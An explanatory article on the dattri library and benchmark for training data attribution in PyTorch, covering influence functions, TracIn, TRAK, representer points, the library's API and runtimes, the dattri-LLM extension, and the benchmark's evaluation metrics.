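# dattri: a library and benchmark for training data attribution

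## What training data attribution is and which methods dattri implements

dattri is an open-source software library for training data attribution, which means estimating how much each training example contributed to a given output of a machine learning model. It works with models written in PyTorch, a widely used deep learning framework. Jiaqi Ma's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed it with co-authors at the University of Michigan, and Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, presented it as a spotlight poster at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference. The library puts a range of attribution methods behind one interface and supplies retrained models for testing them.

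Training data attribution can help find the mislabeled pictures that hurt an image classifier, decide whose recordings a company should pay for when it sells AI-generated music, and choose what to train a model on. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, lists all three uses.

### The attribution problem

Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ was trained on $n$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$. To help explain the model's output on a test example $z'$, an attribution method assigns each training example $z_i$ a number called the attribution score, $\tau(z', z_i)$. Several of dattri's benchmark settings have 5,000 training examples and 500 test examples, so each requires 2.5 million scores.

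The number usually represents how the model's output on $z'$ would change if $z_i$ had not been in the training set. Measuring this directly means deleting $z_i$, retraining the model and comparing the outputs. Doing so for each of 5,000 training examples would take 5,000 training runs, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) already described this approach as "prohibitively slow" for the models of its day. The methods in the 2024 paper therefore use one trained model or a handful, and work mostly from gradients. A gradient is the vector of rates at which the loss (the error measure that training minimizes) or some other output changes with each parameter.

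### Influence functions

Koh and Liang took the influence function from robust statistics. Suppose $z_i$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss. The best parameters then shift slightly. Near its minimum the training loss looks like a quadratic bowl, whose shape is the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. One Newton step in that bowl gives the shift:

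$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i).$$

Removing the example amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the chain rule turns the parameter shift into a change in test loss. dattri drops the minus sign, so the score is

$$\tau_{\text{IF}}(z', z_i) = \nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i).$$

A positive score means that removing $z_i$ would raise the loss on $z'$ by roughly $\tau/n$. The inverse Hessian shrinks directions in which the loss curves sharply, where the other training examples tightly constrain the parameters, and magnifies directions in which they constrain them only weakly.

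The derivation assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and parameters exactly at its minimum. Neural networks don't meet these assumptions. The standard fix is regularization, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$, to $H$ so that the inverse is stable. Koh and Liang tested this on a convolutional network that had not converged and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss. That is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, the check covered the 100 most influential examples for one test point, and each retraining run continued from the existing parameters instead of starting over.

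Then there is the matter of inverting $H$. dattri's 2024 paper includes four ways to do it.

The explicit method builds the Hessian and inverts it, which takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for $p$ parameters. This is feasible for a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters. For the ResNet-9 image classifier in dattri's benchmark, which has 4.83 million, the Hessian would have about 23 trillion entries. Wang and colleagues apply the explicit method only to the last layer, which ignores any influence through the other layers.

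Conjugate gradients (CG) finds $H^{-1}v$ without forming the matrix $H$. It minimizes $\frac{1}{2}t^\top H t - v^\top t$ over $t$, and each step uses one product of $H$ with a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. An exact answer can take $p$ steps, so in practice one stops early and accepts the error. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that CG is less common for neural networks than for other large linear systems because each step needs a pass over the full training set.

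LiSSA, a stochastic alternative, makes do with small random batches. It starts from $r_0 = v$ and repeats

$$r_j = v + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde{H} + \lambda I)\big)\, r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde{H}$ is the Hessian on the current batch. The sequence settles around $\frac{1}{\alpha}(H+\lambda I)^{-1}v$, and a final multiplication by $\alpha$ gives the answer. Koh and Liang found this significantly faster than CG. The price is sampling noise and more settings to choose: if $\alpha$ is too large the recursion blows up, and if it is too small, or the recursion too short, the flat directions never catch up.

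*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) introduced Arnoldi iteration to this problem to find the Hessian's top eigenvectors, the directions of strongest curvature. The method then projects every gradient onto those few directions, so inversion only requires dividing by the eigenvalues, as *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) explains. This takes little compute, but large eigenvalues become small in the inverse, so the method keeps the directions that matter least there and discards those that matter most. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* also tried keeping the top directions of the inverse, which took about 50 times as long. In a retrieval test on a convolutional network, this did slightly better with 10 directions and no better with 100. That single test doesn't establish how much useful signal the discarded directions hold.

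### TracIn, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos

TracIn estimates how much each training example lowered the loss on a test example $z'$ during the actual training run. At step $t$, stochastic gradient descent moves the parameters by $-\eta_t \nabla L(z_t, \theta_t)$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $z_t$ is the training example used. To first order, this lowers the loss on $z'$ by $\eta_t \nabla L(z', \theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_t, \theta_t)$. A training example's score is the sum of these reductions over every step that used it. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, tested the first-order approximation on a small digit classifier and found a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss.

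Replaying every step is impractical, so the working version, TracInCP, sums over $k$ checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training:

$$\tau_{\text{TracIn}}(z', z_i) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z', \theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_i, \theta_t).$$

This treats each example as if training visited it once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate, and with the gradient it has at the checkpoint. It also assumes plain gradient descent. Garima and colleagues expect the same formula to work for other optimizers such as Adam, but their derivation does not cover them.

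TracIn doesn't use a Hessian or require the model to have converged. Wang and colleagues note that it in effect replaces the $H^{-1}$ in influence functions with the identity matrix. The two methods also estimate different things. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example. If the training set holds two copies of the same image, deleting one changes almost nothing, so both get a removal score near zero even if the pair matters a great deal. Garima and colleagues count this against influence functions, since TracIn would credit both copies. But near zero is the correct answer for a user who wants to know what happens when one example is removed. dattri's benchmark relies heavily on retrained models, so it mostly tests how well TracIn predicts the effect of removing examples.

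Grad-Dot simplifies TracIn by using a single checkpoint and dropping the learning rate, which leaves $\nabla L(z')\cdot\nabla L(z_i)$. The choice of checkpoint matters because gradients are tiny once training has converged, and Garima and colleagues warn that using only the final checkpoint can give noisy scores. In their digit experiment, one checkpoint from the middle of training tracked the full TracIn scores better than the last one did.

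Grad-Cos divides the same product by the lengths of both gradients, so that only their directions count. This is meant to correct for some outlying training examples whose very large gradients make them look influential for everything, a problem that *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes. Garima and colleagues had the same problem and filtered misclassified examples out of their lists. But gradient length can also carry useful information. In a logistic regression on handwritten 1s and 7s, Koh and Liang found that leaving out the factor for an example's training loss, which Grad-Cos cancels, made many unimportant examples look influential.

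### A two-parameter example

A model with two parameters can show how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose the test gradient is $(1, 1)$, training example A has gradient $(2, 0)$, and training example B has gradient $(0, 1)$. The Hessian is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.5, so the loss is steep in the first parameter and flat in the second.

Grad-Dot takes the dot product of the gradients, so A scores 2 and B scores 1. The influence function first divides by the curvature, so A scores $2/4 = 0.5$ and B scores $1/0.5 = 2$, which reverses the order. A has the larger gradient, but it affects a parameter that the rest of the data constrains tightly, while B affects one that can change more easily.

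| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 2 | 1 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Influence function, exact inverse | 0.5 | 2 |
| Influence function, $\lambda = 3$ | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| LiSSA, $\alpha = 0.25$, one step | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| LiSSA, $\alpha = 0.25$, ten steps | 0.5 | 1.54 |
| Arnoldi, one eigenvector | 0.5 | 0 |

The LiSSA rows use the full Hessian instead of random batches. A still scores higher after one step, but B scores higher after the second. Arnoldi with a single eigenvector keeps only the steep direction, so it gives B a score of zero, even though B is the more influential example by the exact formula. Regularization, which people introduced to keep the inverse stable, can also change which example ranks first. It makes the two curvatures more similar, so the scores tie at $\lambda = 3$ and A ranks first at any larger value, as in Grad-Dot.

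Something similar happens with real images. When Koh and Liang removed the inverse Hessian from their scores for images of 1s and 7s, every training image with the test image's label was scored as helpful and every other image as harmful. Many of the harmful images actually had the same label as the test image.

### Representer point selection

Representer point selection (RPS) ignores all but the last layer of the network, and in return gets an exact sum. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, write the model's raw class scores as $\Theta_1 f$, where $f$ is the vector of features that the earlier layers produce and $\Theta_1$ is the last layer's weight matrix. Suppose training includes a penalty $\lambda\lVert\Theta_1\rVert^2$ on those weights (the "L2" in dattri's name for the method, RPS-L2). At a point where the gradient is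 zero, the penalty's pull exactly balances the pull of the data, and solving for the weights gives

$$\Theta_1 = \sum_i \alpha_i f_i^\top, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial L(z_i)}{\partial(\Theta_1 f_i)}.$$

Multiplying the final-layer weights by the test example's features $f'$ gives its class scores as a sum with one term per training example, $\alpha_i f_i^\top f'$. This term is the attribution score of training example $z_i$. It is large when $z_i$ and the test example have similar features and the model's loss on $z_i$ is still sensitive to that example's class scores.

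The balance has to be precise, so Yeh and colleagues fine-tune the last layer after ordinary training. If the model was trained without the penalty, they fit a new last layer that reproduces the old outputs. On a standard image classifier, this took under a minute and the outputs agreed almost perfectly. Garima and colleagues object that the result is a different model, whose influences may not be faithful to the original. The close agreement only partly answers this objection, since two last layers can produce the same outputs as a result of different training examples. The method also leaves out any effect a training example had on the earlier layers, where a deep network learns its features.

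### TRAK

By 2023, the field had methods that took little compute but worked poorly on deep networks, and accurate methods that needed thousands of trained models. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) designed *TRAK* to be similarly accurate with only a handful of models. It treats the network as if its output were linear in the parameters near the end of training, which turns a deep classifier into a logistic regression with gradients as its input features.

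For a classifier, the output in *TRAK* is $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The algorithm computes the gradient of $f$ for each example and multiplies it by a random matrix, which shortens it from millions of numbers to perhaps 512 while roughly preserving the inner products between examples. With $\phi$ for a shortened gradient and $\Phi$ for the matrix that stacks them for the whole training set, the score from one model is

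$$\tau_{\text{TRAK}}(z', z_i) = \phi(z')^\top(\Phi^\top R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i),$$

where $R$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $p_i(1-p_i)$. The factor $1-p_i$ plays down examples that the model already gets right. The matrix to invert now has 512 rows, which any laptop can handle.

Wang and colleagues show that this formula is close to the influence function. The gradient of $f$ times $1-p_i$ is exactly the negative gradient of the loss. The matrix in the middle is, up to a constant, the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, a common substitute for the Hessian that needs only first derivatives of the network. TRAK adds the random projection and an ensemble. It trains several models (ten in TRAK-10), each on a random subset of the data, and averages over them. TRAK discards the curvature of the network itself, loses some information in the projection, and requires extra training runs.

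### What the 2024 paper left out and what came later

dattri does not implement Data Shapley, a well-known family of methods based on game theory. Data Shapley values a training example by the average improvement it brings when added to a subset of the other training examples, over all possible subsets. This has attractive fairness properties and handles duplicates sensibly, because some subsets don't contain the other copy. But with $n$ training examples there are $2^{n-1}$ subsets, and even a modest sample of them requires training a great many models. Wang and colleagues say they left such methods out because, although theoretically principled, they require too much computation for "even moderately large models".

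Other libraries existed in 2024. OpenDataVal is a benchmark for data valuation, which typically gives each training example one value for the model's overall performance rather than a separate score for each test example. pyDVL covers Shapley-type valuation and influence functions. Influenciae offers influence functions, TracIn and representer points, but for TensorFlow rather than PyTorch. Deng and colleagues found no comprehensive library for developing a new method, benchmarking it against others and applying it.

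dattri has grown since. The notes for version 0.2.0 from TRAIS-Lab, the name under which the group publishes its code, record the arrival of KNN-Shapley and a reworking of two influence function variants, EK-FAC and DataInf. The package page for version 0.3.0, *A Library for Efficient Data Attribution*, lists seven methods beyond those in the 2024 paper.

Five of them belong to the influence function family. EK-FAC is the most important to know here because later evidence about which methods work best depends on it. It approximates the curvature of each layer as a product of two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the eigenvalues. This makes inversion practical without discarding the directions of lower curvature, which Arnoldi drops. DataInf replaces the inverse of an average with an average of inverses, each of which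 has a simple closed form. RelatIF divides an example's influence by the size of its effect on the whole model, which lowers the ranking of outliers that influence everything. LoGra and GraSS both compress gradients. LoGra projects them layer by layer without building the full vector, and GraSS takes advantage of the many entries that are close to zero.

KNN-Shapley computes Shapley values for a nearest-neighbor classifier and uses them in place of the network's. For this type of classifier, the values have an exact formula that needs no retraining. The last addition, Data Value Embedding, estimates the effect of leaving an example out at a particular point in a specific training run, so the same example can score differently early and late in training.

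## Running an attribution and building a new method

A dattri user starts with a trained PyTorch model, its training data and some test examples. The training script doesn't need to change. The user describes the model in dattri, picks a method and gets back a table of attribution scores.

### From a trained model to a table of scores

The user first writes the training loss as a function of the parameters and a batch of data. PyTorch normally keeps the parameters inside the model object, but its `torch.func` module lets the user pass them in separately. dattri can then differentiate the loss with respect to the parameters and swap in another checkpoint's parameters without editing the model.

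The user passes this function to an `AttributionTask` object, together with the model and one or more checkpoints. The model object may be untrained, according to TRAIS Lab's documentation, because dattri uses it only for its computation graph, the sequence of operations that turns inputs into outputs. The trained parameters come from the checkpoints, which can be dictionaries in memory or paths to files. Ensembles and TracIn need a list of checkpoints. Models with their own loading routine, such as those from Hugging Face, also need a short loading function.

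The task can also include a target function, which defines the output to explain. The default is the loss. The sign of an influence function score depends on this choice. A positive score marks a helpful training example when the target is the loss, but a harmful one when the target is the log-odds of the correct class.

The next step is to create the attributor. For influence functions with conjugate gradients, this is `IFAttributorCG`, which takes the task, a maximum number of iterations and the regularization strength $\lambda$. The default $\lambda$ of zero is risky for a neural network because the Hessian can have zero or negative eigenvalues, and conjugate gradients is only guaranteed to work when all of them are positive. The quick-start example in *A Library for Efficient Data Attribution* uses 0.01, even for a simple logistic regression.

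The user finishes by calling two methods on the attributor. The first, `cache`, takes the full training set, which is necessary even for a few scores because the Hessian depends on all the training data. The second, `attribute`, takes the training and test examples that the user wants scores for. The amount of work `cache` does depends on the attributor. According to TRAIS Lab's *Attributors*, the documentation page for these classes, the conjugate gradient version only stores the data loader (the object that delivers examples in batches), while the Arnoldi version computes its eigenvectors and RPS refits the last layer.

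The result is a matrix of scores with one row per training example and one column per test example. Sorting a column ranks the training examples by their influence on one test example. The quick-start example attributes 100 test digits to 1,000 training digits. Rows and columns can be identified only by their position, so neither data loader should shuffle, or the scores will be matched to the wrong images.

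To switch methods, the user creates a different attributor from the same task, sometimes with an extra input. `TracInAttributor` covers TracIn, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos. The user sets its weights to the learning rates for TracIn and to ones for the other two, and turns on gradient normalization for Grad-Cos. TRAK needs a function that returns the probability of the correct label, and RPS needs the name of the final layer. Argument order also differs, since TRAK's `attribute` takes the test loader first and the others take the training loader first.

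Keeping attribution separate from training lets a researcher study a model that someone else trained, provided the data is available, and compare methods on exactly the same parameters. But a checkpoint holds much less information than a training run. It doesn't record which examples shared a batch, and it usually omits the optimizer's internal state. The missing information matters a lot for methods that try to follow the training run step by step, but little for influence functions, which in theory depend only on the final parameters.

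### Reusable parts

Someone inventing a method can work one level down, with the functions that dattri's own attributors use. The most basic of these is the Hessian-vector product, `hvp`. It relies on the identity

$$Hv = \nabla_\theta\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta)^\top v\big).$$

The code takes the inner product of the loss gradient with $v$ and differentiates the resulting number, so it never has to form the matrix $H$. TRAIS Lab's *Hessian, HVP, and IHVP* documents two ways to differentiate twice. The default runs PyTorch's usual backward pass twice, which works with most operations but uses more memory. The alternative combines a backward pass with a forward pass and uses less memory, but some operations don't support it.

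dattri can compute the inverse-Hessian-vector product, $H^{-1}v$, explicitly or with conjugate gradient, LiSSA or Arnoldi. With the Hessian from the earlier two-parameter example, which had 4 and 0.5 on its diagonal, and $v = (1,1)$, the product is $(0.25, 2)$.

Each function also has an "at_x" variant, such as `ihvp_at_x_cg`, which fixes the parameters and data in advance and accepts only new vectors. In attribution, the trained model and training set stay the same while $v$ is each of hundreds of test gradients in turn, so this variant can reuse part of the computation. The ordinary version is better when the parameters or data change between calls.

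The influence function attributors compute these products within a common template. One pair of methods generates a vector for each training and test example, by default its gradient. A second pair transforms these vectors, and the attributor then takes inner products between the training and test vectors. `IFAttributorCG` transforms only the test side. Because the Hessian is symmetric, the score is the same whichever side the inverse multiplies. A benchmark setting with 500 test examples and 5,000 training examples therefore needs 500 solves instead of 5,000. A new method of this type can override one or two of the four methods and inherit the rest.

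Random projection reduces the storage that gradients need. A ResNet-9 gradient takes about 19 MB at four bytes per entry, so the gradients of 5,000 training examples would take 97 GB. Projecting each gradient to 512 numbers reduces the total to 10 MB. The function `random_project` builds the projector. Its seed must be the same for training and test gradients, because inner products between vectors from different projections are meaningless.

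dattri also supports dropout ensembling. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training and is normally disabled afterward. dattri's `activate_dropout` turns it back on, so one checkpoint yields many slightly different models to average over, without training each one separately. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (2024), from the same group, tests this idea and a related one that trains only small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, on top of a shared model. For TRAK on a music-generating model, one full model with three adapters scored about as well as five independently trained models, and took 78% less time to train and 60% less time to compute attributions.

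### TRAK with an Arnoldi projection

To show how these parts combine, the 2024 paper builds a new method by replacing TRAK's random projection with an Arnoldi projection. In code, `arnoldi_project` replaces `random_project`. Both return a function that projects gradients to fewer dimensions, so the code after that point can stay the same, but their inputs differ. According to TRAIS Lab's *Random Projection*, a random projector needs little more than the size of the gradients and a seed, while `arnoldi_project` also needs the loss function and data because it looks for the directions in which the loss curves most.

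The swap is easy to make, but it affects TRAK's scores only by changing which directions the projection keeps. If an invertible matrix $A$ rescales or mixes the entries of every shortened gradient, the matrix that TRAK inverts, $\Phi^\top R\,\Phi$, becomes $A\,\Phi^\top R\,\Phi A^\top$. Its inverse cancels the copies of $A$ in the two gradients, so the score doesn't change. Any rescaling by eigenvalues inside the Arnoldi step therefore has no effect on TRAK.

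A random projection keeps a blend of all directions, while Arnoldi keeps the steep directions, which count for least after the curvature correction. Arnoldi has the same drawback in influence functions. So there is no strong theoretical reason to expect the hybrid to beat ordinary TRAK. The example does show that trying such an idea takes very little code, which was its purpose.

### Time and memory

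The methods differ greatly in running time. The 2024 paper reports times on one A40, a data center GPU with 48 GB of memory. These are the results for the benchmark's small MNIST network, which classifies handwritten digits and has about 109,000 parameters.

| Method | Time | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| RPS | 1 s | refits and compares at the last layer |
| TRAK-1 | 1.8 s | shortened gradients, one model |
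| Grad-Dot | 9 s | full gradients, one model |
| TRAK-50 | 68 s | shortened gradients, 50 models |
| IF, conjugate gradients | 611 s | repeated Hessian products for each test example |
| IF, explicit Hessian | out of memory | stores and inverts the full Hessian |

The explicit method fails because the network's Hessian fills the card's entire memory, leaving no room for the model, the data or the solver. With 109,000 parameters, the Hessian has 11.9 billion entries, which take up about 48 GB at four bytes each. The Hessian of the benchmark's logistic regression takes up only 0.25 GB. The network has 14 times as many parameters as the logistic regression, so its Hessian is 193 times as large.

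On ResNet-9, conjugate gradients and LiSSA run out of memory too. They never build the Hessian, so the problem is probably the double differentiation, which has to keep the intermediate results of the first pass while computing the second. Users can try the differentiation mode that uses less memory, use smaller batches and lose some accuracy, or set `layer_name` to limit the calculation to certain layers.

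TRAK's times in the table are short, but they almost certainly leave out the training of the ensemble. An attributor starts from finished checkpoints, and TRAK-50's 68 seconds works out to 1.4 seconds per model, less than the 1.8 seconds TRAK-1 takes with a single model that already exists. dattri supplies checkpoints for its benchmark settings, but someone with their own model has to train the other 49. If one training run takes an hour, TRAK-50 needs about two extra days of computing before attribution starts. For that user, Grad-Dot or TRAK-1 is a good starting point, and dropout can add members to the ensemble with much less computing than training new models. Whether the more compute-intensive methods are worth using depends on their accuracy, which the benchmark measures.

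### Larger models and dattri-LLM

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *dattri-LLM* that dattri's projected attributors can handle models with around a billion parameters on one GPU, but that the library doesn't support models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters spread over several GPUs. The largest model they test has 111 billion parameters, which take up 222 GB at two bytes each. That is more than any single GPU in their experiments can hold, and the gradient for one training example has as many entries as the model has parameters. In September 2026 they introduced dattri-LLM, a separate library for models of this size that reuses some of dattri's utilities.

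Its main trick is to avoid writing gradients out in full when that would be wasteful. Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ with $N_o$ rows and $N_i$ columns. For a text of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), let $a_t$ be the layer's input at token $t$ and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output there. The gradient for the weights is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t a_t^\top.$$

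The library can store this sum in materialized form, as a matrix with $N_iN_o$ entries, or in factorized form, as the vectors $a_t$ and $g_t$, which contain $T(N_i+N_o)$ numbers in total. Both forms are exact. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the factorized form is smaller for texts under 2,048 tokens.

Inner products don't require the full matrix either. For two examples with factors $(a_t, g_t)$ and $(a'_s, g'_s)$, the inner product of their gradients is

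$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s}(a_t\cdot a'_s)(g_t\cdot g'_s).$$

The factorized form compares every token in one text with every token in the other, so its computation grows with $T^2$ for each pair of examples. Materializing takes a lot of computation once per example, but each comparison afterwards takes little. With 512-token texts and the same layer, comparing one example with one other takes roughly 2 billion operations in factorized form and 17 billion in materialized form. Comparing a batch of 32 with another batch of 32 takes 2.2 trillion operations in factorized form and only 0.57 trillion in materialized form. dattri-LLM estimates the computation each form needs for each layer and operation, then picks the form that needs less. When Liu and colleagues tested this rule on a 410-million-parameter model, it was never more than about 2.8% slower than using whichever single form was faster throughout.

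dattri-LLM also reconnects attribution with training. A normal training step computes $a_t$ and $g_t$ anyway, but keeps only the combined gradient for the batch. The library attaches hooks, small functions that PyTorch runs as data passes through a layer, to save the separate pieces. The user creates a `HookManager`, here named `hm`, and puts the existing training call inside a `with hm.collect()` block. The training loop doesn't change, and the saved gradients can serve several attribution methods later.

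The hooks can also change which data a model learns from during training. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on general instructions while dropping the half of each batch whose gradients aligned least with the gradient of an example from a dialogue-summarizing task. The model did better on that task than one trained on everything, as expected given that the selection used an example from the task. They describe the overhead as negligible, but only relative to a purpose-built implementation of the same technique. A step took 146 milliseconds, compared with 89 for ordinary training.

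Liu and colleagues compared the speed of dattri-LLM with that of three other libraries, LogIX, Kronfluence and Bergson, on four H200 GPUs. They ran Grad-Dot, EK-FAC and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction. On average, dattri-LLM processed 3.2 times as many training sequences per second as the fastest of the other three, and only dattri-LLM completed all three methods at 110 billion parameters. Its lead narrows as models grow, falling for EK-FAC from 6.8 times at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.3 times at 32 billion. For Grad-Dot at 110 billion, it is 1.4 times. Part of the lead over Bergson and Kronfluence on EK-FAC and K-FAC comes from compression, since dattri-LLM shrank each layer's factors to 64 dimensions and the other two used full-size curvature matrices. In a smaller test without compression, EK-FAC took 223 seconds in dattri-LLM, 278 in Bergson and 347 in Kronfluence.

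On a 110-billion-parameter model, EK-FAC processed 5.6 sequences of 512 tokens per second. At that rate, a billion tokens of fine-tuning data would take about four days, and a trillion tokens of pretraining data about eleven years. More GPUs would shorten this, but for now the library seems much better suited to fine-tuning sets than to whole pretraining corpora.

Liu and colleagues also ran a leave-one-out test to check the accuracy of the attribution scores. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 512 short text sequences. They repeated the training run 50 times, each time removing one sequence from its batch and keeping everything else fixed, and measured how the loss changed on 64 other sequences. The test score is the average rank correlation between these changes and the attribution scores.

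The best result came from AdamW-influence, a method from Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. It builds on an older formula that follows a removed example through the rest of training. If the example $z_i$ appeared at step $s$ of $T$, the estimated change in the loss on $z'$ is

$$\eta_s \nabla L(z', \theta_T)^\top \Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_t H_t)\Big] \nabla L(z_i, \theta_s).$$

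Each factor in the product describes how one later training step shrinks, stretches or turns the original disturbance. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models train with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients. AdamW-influence also accounts for the disturbance's effect on those averages. In Deng and colleagues' own tests on GPT-2, this raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate.

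In dattri-LLM's test, AdamW-influence scored 0.845 and MAGIC, a method that differentiates through the entire training run, scored 0.833. With only 50 removed sequences and one training seed, the test is too small to separate them. Both took around 20 minutes, and both ran out of GPU memory on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A reduced version of AdamW-influence, which uses a random sample of each layer's gradient entries, seems more useful in practice. It scored 0.762 on GPT-2 in 28 seconds and 0.633 on a model with 7 billion parameters. EK-FAC with the compression from the speed comparison scored only 0.303 on the 7-billion-parameter model, and nobody has checked its accuracy at 110 billion parameters.

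The test conditions were also favorable. Training lasted 16 steps at a low learning rate, and Deng and colleagues find that this kind of estimate gets worse with higher learning rates and longer runs. When they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation for AdamW-influence dropped from 0.67 to 0.28 as the learning rate rose.

All of these comparisons come from dattri-LLM's own developers, and outsiders may not be able to repeat them yet. The paper's abstract gives an address for the source code, but Liu and colleagues promise the official release only "upon acceptance of the paper". The code did not appear to be public in early December 2026.

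## Comparing methods with dattri's benchmark

Nobody knows the true attribution scores for a deep network, so dattri's benchmark evaluates methods with three indirect tests. Two compare a method's scores with the results of retraining the model on less data, and the third checks whether the scores help find mislabeled examples. The 2024 paper left out data selection, another common test, because earlier work had found problems with using it to compare methods.

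### Leave-one-out correlation

Leave-one-out (LOO) correlation measures how well a method predicts the change in a model's output when one training example is deleted and the model is retrained. It is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual changes over all training examples. A value of 1 means the two lie on an upward-sloping straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

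This test is harder than Koh and Liang's check on 100 highly influential examples because it covers all 5,000 training examples, most of which probably have almost no effect on any given test image.

### Linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) removes many examples at once. It uses $s$ random subsets $A_1, \dots, A_s$ of the training set, all of the same size, and one model trained on each. Let $f(z', \theta_{A_j})$ be the output on test example $z'$ of the model trained on $A_j$. For classifiers, Wang and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct class. The method's prediction for that model is the sum of its scores over the subset, and LDS is the Spearman correlation between outputs and predictions:

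$$\text{LDS}(\tau, z') = \text{Spearman}\Big(\big\{f(z', \theta_{A_j})\big\}_{j=1}^{s},\ \Big\{\sum_{z_i \in A_j}\tau(z', z_i)\Big\}_{j=1}^{s}\Big).$$

Spearman correlation compares only the order of the values. Suppose a method gives four training examples the scores 3, 1, −1 and 0, and someone trains four models, each on two of those examples.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Rank | Output after retraining | Rank |
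|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 3 |
| {2, 4} | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 2 |
| {3, 4} | −1 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |

The method ranks the best and worst subsets correctly but swaps the middle two. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the LDS is $1 - \frac{6 \cdot 2}{4(4^2-1)} = 0.8$.

Adding 10 to every score raises each sum by 20, but the order stays the same and the LDS is still 0.8. A constant shift doesn't change Pearson correlation either, so neither LDS nor LOO correlation tests whether a score of zero means "no effect". A company that pays musicians in proportion to their scores would need to know this. The first musician would earn three times as much as the second with the original scores, but only 18% more with the shifted scores (13 and 11).

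LDS and LOO correlation can also disagree when the training set contains duplicates. Suppose a model's output on a test image is 1 if the training set includes at least one of two identical photographs, and 0 otherwise. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so the correct leave-one-out score is zero for both. In random half-size subsets, though, the output is always 1 when the first copy is included and 1 only about half the time when it isn't, so including either copy raises the output by about 0.5 on average. LDS therefore favors a method that credits both copies, as TracIn does, while LOO correlation favors one that credits neither.

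LDS also relies on the assumption that the effects of individual examples add up. In the photograph example they don't, because having both copies is no better than having one. So even a method with the best possible scores can have an LDS below 1.

### Finding mislabeled examples

For the third test, the benchmark's developers gave some training images wrong labels before training. The attribution method then ranks the training examples by self-influence, $\tau(z_i, z_i)$, which is an example's score for the model's output on that same example. Few other images support a wrong label, so a model that learns it does so mostly from the mislabeled image itself. Mislabeled examples should therefore come near the top of the ranking, where a person can check them first.

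The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random mislabeled example ranks above a random correctly labeled one, with ties counting as half. If two mislabeled examples score 5 and 2 and two correctly labeled ones score 3 and 1, the mislabeled example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

Grad-Cos can't do better than chance here because the cosine of the angle between any vector and itself is 1, so every training example has a self-influence of 1. This result doesn't show how well Grad-Cos compares different examples.

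A high AUC doesn't say much about attribution either. In a logistic regression, the gradient for an image $x$ is $(p-y)x^\top$, where $p$ holds the predicted class probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the labeled class and 0 elsewhere. Grad-Dot's self-influence is then

$$\lVert p-y\rVert^2\,\lVert x\rVert^2,$$

which is large when the model gets the label badly wrong or the image has many bright pixels. Simply sorting the images by their loss would probably find many of the same mistakes, and it requires no attribution method at all. The 2024 comparison doesn't include that baseline, so it can't show how much attribution adds.

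### The settings and the supplied models

The 2024 benchmark has six settings. *A Library for Efficient Data Attribution* lists a seventh, GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, which is more than nine times as large as any of the others.

| Data | Model | Parameters | Training / test examples | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-10, handwritten digits | Logistic regression | 7,840 | 5,000 / 500 | LOO, LDS, AUC |
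| MNIST-10 | Three-layer network | 0.11 million | 5,000 / 500 | LOO, LDS, AUC |
| CIFAR-2, photographs in two classes | ResNet-9 | 4.83 million | 5,000 / 500 | LDS |
| CIFAR-10, photographs in ten classes | ResNet-9 | 4.83 million | 5,000 / 500 | AUC |
| MAESTRO, piano performances | Music Transformer | 13.3 million | 5,000 / 178 | LDS |
| Shakespeare | nanoGPT | 10.7 million | 3,921 / 435 | LDS |
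| WikiText-2 (added later) | GPT-2 | 124 million | 4,656 / 481 | LDS |

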